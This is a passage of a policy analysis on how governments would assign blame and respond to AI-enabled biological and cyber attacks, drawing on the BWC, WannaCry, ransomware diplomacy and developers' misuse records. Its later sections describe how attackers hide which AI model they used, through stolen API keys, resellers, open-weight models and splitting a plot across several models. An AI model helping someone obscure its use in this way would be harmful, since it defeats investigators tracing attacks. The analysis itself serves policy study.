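The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted occasional visits, and let international teams investigate suspected violations.

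The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Governments met again that November to review the convention, while Americans were still falling ill from anthrax. On the last day, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The other delegations were furious, and the meeting adjourned for a year to avoid complete failure. When it resumed in 2002, governments agreed only to hold annual discussions on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security.

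The United States continued to oppose the protocol after the anthrax letters because the attack seemed to confirm its position. The protocol would have monitored governments, but the suspect was an individual. The Army's laboratory was publicly known, and visiting inspectors would probably not have noticed a missing gram of spores. A few weeks before the review conference, President Bush had proposed that countries instead make biological weapons a crime under their own laws and give the UN a procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. Resolution 1540 later made the first proposal binding.

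Supporters of the protocol reasonably replied that governments have run by far the largest biological weapons programmes, and that a terrorist could steal from one. But the protocol also lacked several advantages that had helped the CWC in the Senate.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1995–97 | BWC protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the text | Finished and signed before the Tokyo attack | Still a draft, with disputes unresolved |
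| American industry | Chemical companies in favour | Drug companies opposed to the proposed visits |
| American programme affected | An arsenal that the Army was already destroying | Biodefence research that was about to grow |
| Deadline | 29 April 1997 | None |
| Official US position before the attack | In favour | Against |

The last row probably matters most. It qualifies Birkland's finding that officials turn to proposals already at hand, because a detailed protocol was available and the United States, the most powerful government, did not want it. American support probably would not have been enough anyway. China, Iran and Pakistan had their own objections, which they did not have to press once the United States had rejected the draft.

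### Biodefence and suspicion abroad

The anthrax letters led the United States to raise its civilian biodefence budget from several hundred million dollars in 2001 to roughly $4 billion the next year. The money paid for vaccines, drug stockpiles and many new laboratories for handling dangerous germs.

This spending could look threatening to other countries, because a scientist testing a vaccine against a weapon may first have to make the weapon. A week before the September 11 attacks, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Pentagon officials also planned to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain that might defeat existing vaccines. The United States called this work defensive, and it may well have been, but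 American officials would hardly have accepted that explanation from Iran. The United States had also just rejected a system of visits that could have offered other countries some reassurance.

More laboratories also meant more people with access to deadly pathogens. If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the attack that led to the expansion came from inside the biodefence programme. After an AI-enabled epidemic, governments would again have good reasons to expand such research, but doing so would again give their rivals reason to worry. Inviting foreign scientists into the new laboratories from the start would help reassure them, though a frightened government would be reluctant to do so.

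### When the source is in dispute

The largest biological attack in American history went unrecognised for a year. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed restaurant workers' hygiene until the group fell apart and its members began to talk about the attack.

Governments may also hide the source of an outbreak. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed about 70 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth within a year, but the Russian government did not admit it until 1992.

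COVID-19 led to a similar but much larger dispute. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while President Trump and his secretary of state pointed to a laboratory in that city as the source. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April, China's ambassador hinted at a consumer boycott, and the next month China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. China said the tariffs were a response to unfair pricing, but few Australians believed it.

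A team of international and Chinese scientists visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" origin of COVID-19. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said the question needed more study, but China refused a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely than a spillover from animals. That June a WHO advisory group judged that the available evidence favoured a spillover, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data the group requested. American intelligence agencies had agreed by 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

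Russia's accusations in 2022 rested on very little evidence, unlike the dispute over COVID-19, which began with real uncertainty. Two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Security Council that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons and studying how birds and bats might spread disease. The United States had funded work at Ukrainian public health laboratories for years, largely to secure the pathogens they held. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

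Russia then used the BWC's procedures to call a formal meeting of the treaty's members in September 2022, but they reached no agreement. In October it lodged the first complaint to the Council under the treaty and asked for a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the commission; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten Council members abstained.

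The ten abstentions are the most worrying part of this record. Most of these governments probably did not believe Russia, but they preferred not to take sides. If the United States blamed an engineered epidemic on a group sheltered by a rival, many countries might also refuse to take sides, even if the American evidence was much better than Russia's. The accused government could also follow China and Russia in responding with counter-accusations, which are easy to make and can't be disproved for years.

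### Who would investigate

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, is the main international means of investigating a suspected biological attack. Any member state can report a possible use of chemical or biological weapons, and the secretary-general can then send a team without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. The secretary-general has no standing inspectors and draws on lists of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The team also needs permission to enter the country.

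No secretary-general has used the mechanism for a biological attack. Its best-known use was in Syria in 2013. The Syrian government asked for an investigation in March, but the team did not arrive until August because the UN and the government disagreed over where it could go. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The team confirmed within four weeks that sarin had been used, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

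In 2015 the Council unanimously created a separate body that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas and the Syrian government for using chlorine and sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the findings against the government and vetoed the body's renewal in 2017. The following year the members of the CWC voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own inspectors name those responsible, a power that no international body has for biological weapons.

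The findings against Islamic State caused little dispute among the great powers, which gives some hope that they would cooperate after other attacks by non-state actors. Russia and the United States could both accept an investigation that blamed a group neither of them protected. They would be less likely to cooperate if investigators might find that a government had helped the attackers, and nobody can rule that out at the start.

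Genetic analysis can help trace the pathogen if the attackers altered it, because engineers have habits, such as reusing certain DNA parts, that software can learn to recognise. In a competition that Crook and colleagues analysed in 2022, teams trained programs on tens of thousands of engineered DNA sequences to identify which of more than 1,000 laboratories had made a new sequence. The winning program's first choice was correct about 82% of the time, and its first ten choices included the correct laboratory about 95% of the time.

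These results would be useful to detectives but are far too weak to justify sanctions or a war. Relying on the program's first choice would mean accusing an innocent laboratory 18% of the time. The error rate after an attack would probably be higher, because the sequences tested came from scientists who had openly shared their work, and most were small rings of DNA, not viruses. The program also cannot identify a laboratory missing from its fixed list, such as one in a terrorist's garage. An attacker could also copy another laboratory's style, or rebuild a natural virus exactly and leave few engineering habits to find.

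### Health and weapons diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Investigators and vaccine makers both need pathogen samples. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a response to COVID-19, is meant to make countries share them more quickly. On 19 May 2025 a committee of WHO members approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States took no part, because in January President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO.

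The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex, and sixty must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return manufacturers would set aside some of their vaccines and drugs for the WHO to distribute. According to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026), governments were still negotiating the annex in September 2026. The agreement also gives the WHO no power to inspect laboratories, so it would do little to settle a dispute over an epidemic's origin.

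In 2022, members of the BWC set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification. By August 2026 the group had made progress on a body to review new science, but delegates still disagreed about export controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse risky transfers. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block its report.

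The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to agree on recommendations. In a video message, António Guterres urged delegates to meet that deadline and warned that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Any recommendations will need approval at a review conference in 2027. The treaty still has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, Guterres said, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

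In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001, but he did not explain how the system would work. Neither NTI's account of the August session nor Hürriyet Daily News' list of the recommendations under discussion mentions the proposal, so it seems to have had little influence on the negotiations.

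AI could plausibly help detect a hidden programme by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. However, it could not show what was happening inside a closed laboratory, and Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model trained on data they could not check. A shared system would need all three governments to agree on the data, the software and who would run it before an attack gave each of them a reason to dispute the results.

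## Responses to destructive cyberattacks

Governments have far more experience assigning blame for cyberattacks than for epidemics. No cyberattack is known to have killed hundreds of people, but several have cost billions of dollars or shut down hospitals. States carried out some of these attacks, and criminals tolerated by rival governments carried out others.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding payment to unlock them. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It demanded a ransom but destroyed the data whether or not the victim paid. The shipping company Maersk and the drug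 maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state | North Korea | Russia |
| Time until the US formally blamed it | Seven months | Seven and a half months |
| Governments that joined in | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and others |
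| Main penalties | US charges against three men; US and EU sanctions | US charges against six military intelligence officers; US and EU sanctions |

Both accused governments denied responsibility, and none of the nine men has stood trial. Intelligence agencies reportedly suspected North Korea within weeks of WannaCry, so officials probably spent much of the seven months strengthening the evidence and persuading allies to join in the accusation.

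Only countries friendly to the United States joined it in blaming North Korea for WannaCry. Russia and China did not condemn North Korea, although the attack infected about a thousand computers at Russia's interior ministry and disrupted Chinese universities and petrol stations. Being hit by the same attack was not enough to make rivals join the accusation, at least when the damage was mostly financial.

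WannaCry spread using a hacking technique that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost. Three days after the attack, Putin blamed the United States, naming American intelligence as the original source. Microsoft's president made a similar complaint and compared the loss to the theft of the army's missiles. The United States faced no penalty, but a country whose company had trained the AI model used in a lethal attack should expect the same accusation.

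WannaCry and NotPetya are good evidence of how long it takes to assign blame and who supports the accusation. They are much weaker evidence of how countries would respond to non-state attackers, because in both cases the accused was a government, which others could sanction directly. When criminals are responsible, the attacked country needs the government of the country where they live to arrest them.

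### Colonial Pipeline and the talks with Russia

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of stations ran out.

The FBI named DarkSide within three days. President Biden said that he did not believe the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals lived in Russia, which therefore had some responsibility to deal with them. This distinction allowed Putin to help without admitting anything. Government experts from twenty countries, including Russia, China and the United States, had already agreed on the principle at the UN in 2015, in a voluntary rule that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

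Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June. He gave Putin a list of sixteen kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. By his own account, he also asked how Putin would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Putin replied that it would matter. Putin also complained that Russia had sent Washington roughly eighty enquiries about cyberattacks since the start of 2020 and received no answer. The two agreed that their experts would hold talks.

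Sixteen days later another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and through it up to 1,500 businesses. Biden phoned Putin and said the United States would take any necessary action if Russia did not act. REvil's websites went dark the next week. Nobody has established whether Russia, the United States or the gang itself took them down. The sites returned in September, but American agencies and foreign partners reportedly hacked the gang's servers and forced it offline again in October.

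The talks continued quietly. American officials passed names to Russia, and that autumn the two countries sponsored their first joint UN resolution on responsible behaviour in cyberspace. On 14 January 2022 Russia's FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to REvil at Washington's request, identified 14 members, and seized cash and 20 expensive cars. An American official said one of the arrested men was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

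By then Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert, read the arrests as an offer to keep cooperating on ransomware if the United States held back on sanctions. That reading is plausible, though American officials treated ransomware and Ukraine as separate matters. Russia invaded on 24 February. In April a Russian official said Washington had told Moscow that it was leaving the talks and closing the channel.

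Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly of offences involving stolen bank cards. Four were released in June 2025 because they had already served their sentences in custody. An American court sentenced a Ukrainian member of REvil, whom Poland had arrested and extradited, to more than thirteen years in prison. Russia also valued convicted hackers enough to take back two whom the United States had jailed, in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

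The ransomware talks are the closest precedent for an AI-enabled cyberattack by a gang living in a rival's territory. They show that a rival will arrest criminals it has long tolerated when the request comes from the attacked country's leader, that country does not accuse the rival itself, and both sides have other business to protect. But the arrests came eight months after the pipeline attack, and the cooperation ended less than six weeks later. The arrested men were also expendable to Russia, and nothing in the record suggests that it would have handed over its own intelligence officers.

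### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

While talks with Russia continued, the White House organised a coalition without it, the Counter Ransomware Initiative. More than thirty governments and the European Union attended the first meeting in October 2021. The initiative had more than 70 members by October 2025, when Singapore hosted the first annual summit held outside the United States. Russia and China are not members.

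Members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative share information about attacks, trace ransom payments, and advise countries with little expertise of their own. In 2023 most of them declared that central governments should not pay ransoms. The declaration does not cover private companies, which pay most of the ransoms.

Police working in smaller groups of countries have had more visible success. In February 2024, officers from about ten countries, including Britain and the United States, took over the website of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. They later named its alleged leader, who lives in Russia. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $814 million in ransoms in 2024, down from $1.25 billion the year before. It credited police operations and the growing number of victims who refuse to pay, so the initiative is responsible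 for only part of the fall.

Police action can also make criminals more dangerous. After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, the gang's administrator encouraged its partners to attack hospitals. Two months later, one partner attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

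In November 2024, the Security Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals but passed no resolution. The American delegate accused Russia of letting the gangs operate with impunity. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative, an alliance of countries targeted by ransomware, can make attacks less profitable, but the states most able to arrest the attackers do not belong to it.

### Deaths from attacks on hospitals

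Prosecutors have found it hard to attribute any single death to a cyberattack. In September 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city instead. The detour delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. German prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but concluded that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway. King's College Hospital in London gave the clearest official acknowledgement of such a link in June 2025, when it said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by an attack on a laboratory company a year earlier, had contributed to a patient's death.

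*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the American insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. About 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital, but about 4 in 100 died among those already there when an attack began.

Cyberattacks on hospitals can also disrupt neighbouring ones. A 2023 study by Dameff and colleagues found that when ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35% and confirmed strokes more than doubled. An analysis of WannaCry, however, found no significant increase in deaths at English hospitals. The disruption there was short, and within hours a researcher had found a way to stop the program from spreading.

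These figures give a rough death toll for the attack on forty hospitals described at the start. If each hospital had 300 inpatients and one extra patient in every hundred died, the attack would kill about 120 people. The number could be lower, because many inpatients are younger than Medicare patients, or higher, because the estimate leaves out emergency patients whom ambulances had to take elsewhere. Either way, an attacker would probably have to disable more hospitals, or keep them offline for longer, to kill several hundred people. Most of the deaths would be detectable only through statistics, so a government asking a rival state to make arrests would be relying on a model published months later.

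### The UN Cybercrime Convention

A treaty could oblige states to make such arrests, and one now exists on paper. The older Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has around 80 members, including the United States and Japan. Russia never joined. It objected to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, provided that whoever lawfully controls the data consents.

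Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on one. China voted in favour, while the United States and the EU countries voted against because they feared that the treaty would weaken the Budapest Convention and help governments control what people say online. Negotiations opened on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Western governments took part anyway because they expected a worse text if they stayed away.

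The strategy partly worked. Western delegations kept most political speech out of the list of crimes and secured human rights safeguards, which Iran tried and failed to delete in the final session. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024. Russia and the West agreed on it in the third year of the war in Ukraine, without an attack to prompt them, which suggests that rivals can agree on some things in this field.

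The treaty requires its members to make hacking a crime, to preserve and share electronic evidence, and to run 24-hour contact points. A country that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors. In the cyber scenario, the treaty would fill part of the gap in the Security Council's resolutions, because it does not require proof that the attackers were terrorists and would clearly cover a gang that disabled hospitals for money.

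Critics object mainly to the clauses on evidence. Governments must help one another collect it for any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several large technology companies campaigned against the text, and security researchers warned that it could expose them to prosecution for testing systems in good faith. A government can refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, but repressive governments would have no reason to refuse each other's requests.

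Russia, China, Britain and the European Union were among the 72 signatories to the UN cybercrime treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. Signing does not bind a country to the treaty's duties, and the treaty takes effect only 90 days after the 40th ratification. The UN's convention on organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to come into force. At that pace, the new treaty would take effect in the summer of 2028.

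Even then, Russia could comply by opening a case and failing to pursue it. The sentences for REvil's members were hardly a deterrent, and the treaty has no body that could order a retrial.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Since the summer of 2026, governments have faced a wave of attacks in which AI carries out many of the steps. Many of these attacks involve ARTEX, a free program for testing network defences that was published in July. People still choose the targets. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the user of such a program sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next, working against many targets at once.

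On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In early December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, The Hacker News reported. CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins.

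The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI can still help attackers simply by increasing the speed and scale of their attacks. The Hacker News cites attacks in which the intruders went from picking a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Officials have been slow to name those responsible for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October that reportedly disrupted its payroll and other staff services for more than ten days. It confirmed the attack only on 19 November, after a news report, and did not identify the attackers, Martin reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). AP's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) described it as the first attack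 with an AI tool that the EU had disclosed. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests when it warned on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns against government and infrastructure, as Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

Companies were quicker to link attacks to China. Microsoft linked one ARTEX campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and the security firm CrowdStrike linked another, against more than 200 organisations, to a group based in China. On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to get into FBI and Agriculture Department systems. A Chinese embassy spokesman called such allegations "politically motivated disinformation". President Trump was relaxed about Chinese espionage, according to Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm*: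 "We spy on China, they spy on us."

The FBI sometimes accuses governments openly. Thieves took more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about 29 October, and the bureau blamed North Korea two days later, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Attributing WannaCry had taken seven months. The Binance attribution was faster partly because investigators could trace the money to addresses they associated with a known North Korean campaign. It also helped that the United States had little to lose by accusing North Korea. American agencies then asked cryptocurrency firms, rather than other states, to block the stolen funds, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

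AI companies have largely escaped blame for the attacks. The NCSC's warning, as Martin reports it, mentioned "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to closed ones but named no developer. The FBI, the NSA and CISA did accuse Chinese AI firms in September, but of copying the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry called this unfounded and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China had responded similarly two weeks earlier, after the US Justice Department seized websites that it said Chinese state hackers used. A spokesman called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" and urged it to help uphold international rules, according to *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns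 facts on their head* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

The most prominent joint statement came in June, before the wave. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could upset assumptions about cyber risk within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The same five countries had also taken a common position on WannaCry and NotPetya. Since September, governments have mostly advised their own organisations, with little sign of a common accusation or of new commitments between rivals.

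GitHub, the website that hosted ARTEX, no longer carried it after 8 October, but the program kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, but the spread suggests that withdrawing a dangerous tool is difficult.

### What deaths would change

Costly cyberattacks have led to sanctions, indictments and closer cooperation among allies, but very few commitments between rivals. This is because companies, insurers and taxpayers bore the losses, which left leaders under little pressure to act, and because the great powers hack each other constantly and want to continue. Several hundred deaths would probably create that pressure. But the great powers would still want to hack each other, and a US president who thinks American spies are better than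 China's would have no obvious reason to accept limits on them.

Arrests would be easier to get after a mass-casualty attack than after a ransomware attack. Ransomware gangs want money, and some have handed over decryption keys when lives were at risk. The Düsseldorf attackers did so once police told them they had hit a hospital, and the gang that crippled Ireland's health service in May 2021 gave it the key for free. A government that tolerates such people while they steal would have little to gain from protecting them after they killed large numbers of people. It would probably try them at home, as Russia did with REvil, and might well refuse to let foreign investigators question them. If the attackers also did occasional work for its intelligence service, it would have a strong motive to keep them quiet.

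The risk of force would rise too. NATO's members said in June 2021 that a series of serious cyberattacks might amount to an armed attack, which could lead them to invoke Article 5. No lethal cyberattack has yet tested this position. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking the article after a 2022 attack on its government's computers, which it blamed on Iran, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead. If an attack killed hundreds of people, the government would find it hard to defend such a limited response at home. The obvious next step would be to hack the gang's servers, as the United States and its partners reportedly did to REvil, because this needs no troops and the country hosting the gang can avoid acknowledging it.

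The response would depend heavily on how soon the deaths became known. If only hospital closures were apparent in the first week and the deaths were counted months later, leaders might already have settled for sanctions. If a power cut caused people to freeze to death in their homes, leaders would have much less time to decide. The attacked government would then need a working contact in the country where the attackers lived. American and Russian experts were supposed to provide such a contact, but they stopped meeting in 2022.

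## Tracing the AI model and deciding which state to blame

Even a working contact might be in the wrong country, because attackers could live in one state, use an AI model from a second and reach it through servers in a third. After an AI-enabled attack, investigators would have to find out which model the attackers had used and how they had got hold of it, as well as who was responsible, which they also had to establish after WannaCry. They might get their best evidence from the model, or they might get none from it.

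### What developers' records reveal

Most people use commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT through servers that the developer or a partner runs, so there is usually a record of who asked for what. An investigation typically has four steps:

1. Software flags a suspicious conversation, or police supply a name or an email address.
2. The developer's staff check how the user registered, paid and connected.
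3. They look for other accounts that share any of those details.
4. They read the stored conversations to see what the user wanted and how much the model helped.

The fourth step is the most valuable after an attack because it can help prove uplift, which a genetic test of the pathogen cannot do.

Users also tell models things that can help identify them. Anthropic reported that one user in an operation that compiled dossiers on religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of fake social media accounts who had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions. Registration details can also help identify users. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone had reportedly used the same email address to open a ChatGPT account and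 to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords.

Records might prevent a false accusation. Anthropic traced a spying campaign against roughly fifty organisations, including foreign governments, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. From outside, the campaign could easily have looked like the work of a large state agency. The students may still have been working for one, but a government that knew who they were would have a good reason to investigate further before retaliating.

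A user is usually easier to identify than a sponsor. A group of Russians who used Claude to write software for a drone swarm said they had money from Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged that they were freelancers. OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose working hours and interests fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but it could not independently determine who ran them. The published cases probably make tracing look easier than it is. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 covered only accounts on which it had enough detail.

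Developers may also find the records too late. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not told the police because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning", its head of global policy told a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. Developers can search their records for a known person much more easily than for an unknown plot among hundreds of millions of users, so police may have to catch an attacker before they can learn which model helped.

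A government that relied on such records would also have to persuade other countries to trust a private company. In November 2025 Anthropic said "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. It did not explain how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), and a Chinese spokesman complained of "accusations made without evidence". Publishing the evidence would have taught other hackers what to hide. After a mass killing, the accused country would make the same complaint, and neutral governments would find it more persuasive if the company holding the records came from the accusing country.

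### When the trail is missing or false

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no account to ban and no stored conversations to read. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Europe's code of practice for AI developers acknowledges that monitoring such models after release is difficult, and mainly encourages safeguards before release. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a national surveillance system that runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working.

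If police seize the attackers' computer before anyone wipes it, they can probably identify an open-weight model stored on it. An unaltered copy matches the published file exactly, and a retrained copy usually still resembles the original. But identifying the model doesn't show that its developer or the developer's government was involved, because thousands of people may have the same file and most of them will have no connection to either.

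Stolen access is more misleading because it leaves a trail to the wrong person. Developers identify which customer's software is making a request by its API key, a string of characters. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only other people's keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. If the campaign had killed anyone, the developer might at first have given the police the name of an innocent company.

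Resellers can also obscure who used a model and which model they used. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. Another reseller advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' questions to a different model. An attacker who had bought access from that reseller could name the wrong model in an honest confession.

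Some legitimate services promise not to keep any conversations, which protects trade secrets and patients' data. A platform for virologists used one of these services to conceal its customers' questions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may also use several models for different parts of a plot. Each developer would then see only a part that looked harmless, and the companies that had each helped a little might be based in several countries.

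### One attack with four possible models

Suppose five Indian citizens with no foreign backing release an engineered virus in an Indian city and 2,000 people die. Police catch two of them and learn that AI helped the group complete steps it had previously failed at. Whom India blames could depend heavily on which model the group used, even if everything else about the attack were the same.

If the group used an American commercial model, India would ask for the records under the two countries' 2001 legal assistance treaty. Its politicians could accuse the company of missing obvious warnings and Washington of failing to regulate it. The company would reply that the users had hidden their purpose and that its safeguards had refused their most dangerous requests. India would probably demand identity checks for users, longer storage of records and a duty to warn foreign police. The Canadian case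 suggests that such a dispute can stay between a government and a company. O'Leary wrote that after meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised direct contacts for the country's police and said that it would have reported the attacker's first account under its new criteria.

India would be much quicker to blame a foreign government if police found a Chinese open-weight model on a laptop. India and China have fought over their border, and there would be no company records showing what the model had contributed. Indian officials could say that Beijing had let a company publish a dangerous tool. China would answer that the killers were Indian, that they had removed the safeguards themselves, and that American companies publish open models too. It might even suggest the dangerous knowledge came from an American model, since the United States accuses Chinese firms of distillation, which means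 training a model on another model's answers. China has called distillation "a common practice", according to the Associated Press (2026). India would probably ban Chinese models and press for safety tests before publication, though the ban would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

In the third version, thieves had copied the weights of an unreleased American model and sold them to the group. India could blame the thieves, any country that sheltered them, the company that failed to guard its model and the US government. Washington would say that it was a victim too, but that defence did not stop Putin from blaming American intelligence after WannaCry. India would demand strict security for unreleased models, and the United States might well agree. Criminals are already trying to reach such models. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty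 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to use an unreleased version of Claude, and failed each time.

Politicians have the most freedom to choose which state to blame in the last version, in which the group destroyed its computers and nobody can identify the model. American officials could point out that the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese officials that the most capable models overall are American. Each government would demand evidence from the other and propose controls that would mainly hurt the other's companies. India would do better to demand screening of gene-synthesis orders, which works whichever model the attackers used.

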